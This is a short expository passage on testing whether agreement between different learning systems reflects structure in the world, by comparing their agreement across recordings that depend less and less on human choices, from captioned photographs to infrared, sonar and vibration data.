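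People write a simulation's laws and may build their own concepts into them. Real data avoid this problem, but researchers cannot vary the world as they can a simulation, and people still design every sensor. Researchers could instead compare how much learners agree about the same events across a series of recordings that depend less and less on human choices, from captioned photographs to images from cameras that nobody aims, and then to infrared, sonar and vibration. If agreement falls steadily along the series, human selection probably accounts for much of it. Continued agreement between very different learners at the end of the series would be the best available evidence for structure in the world.
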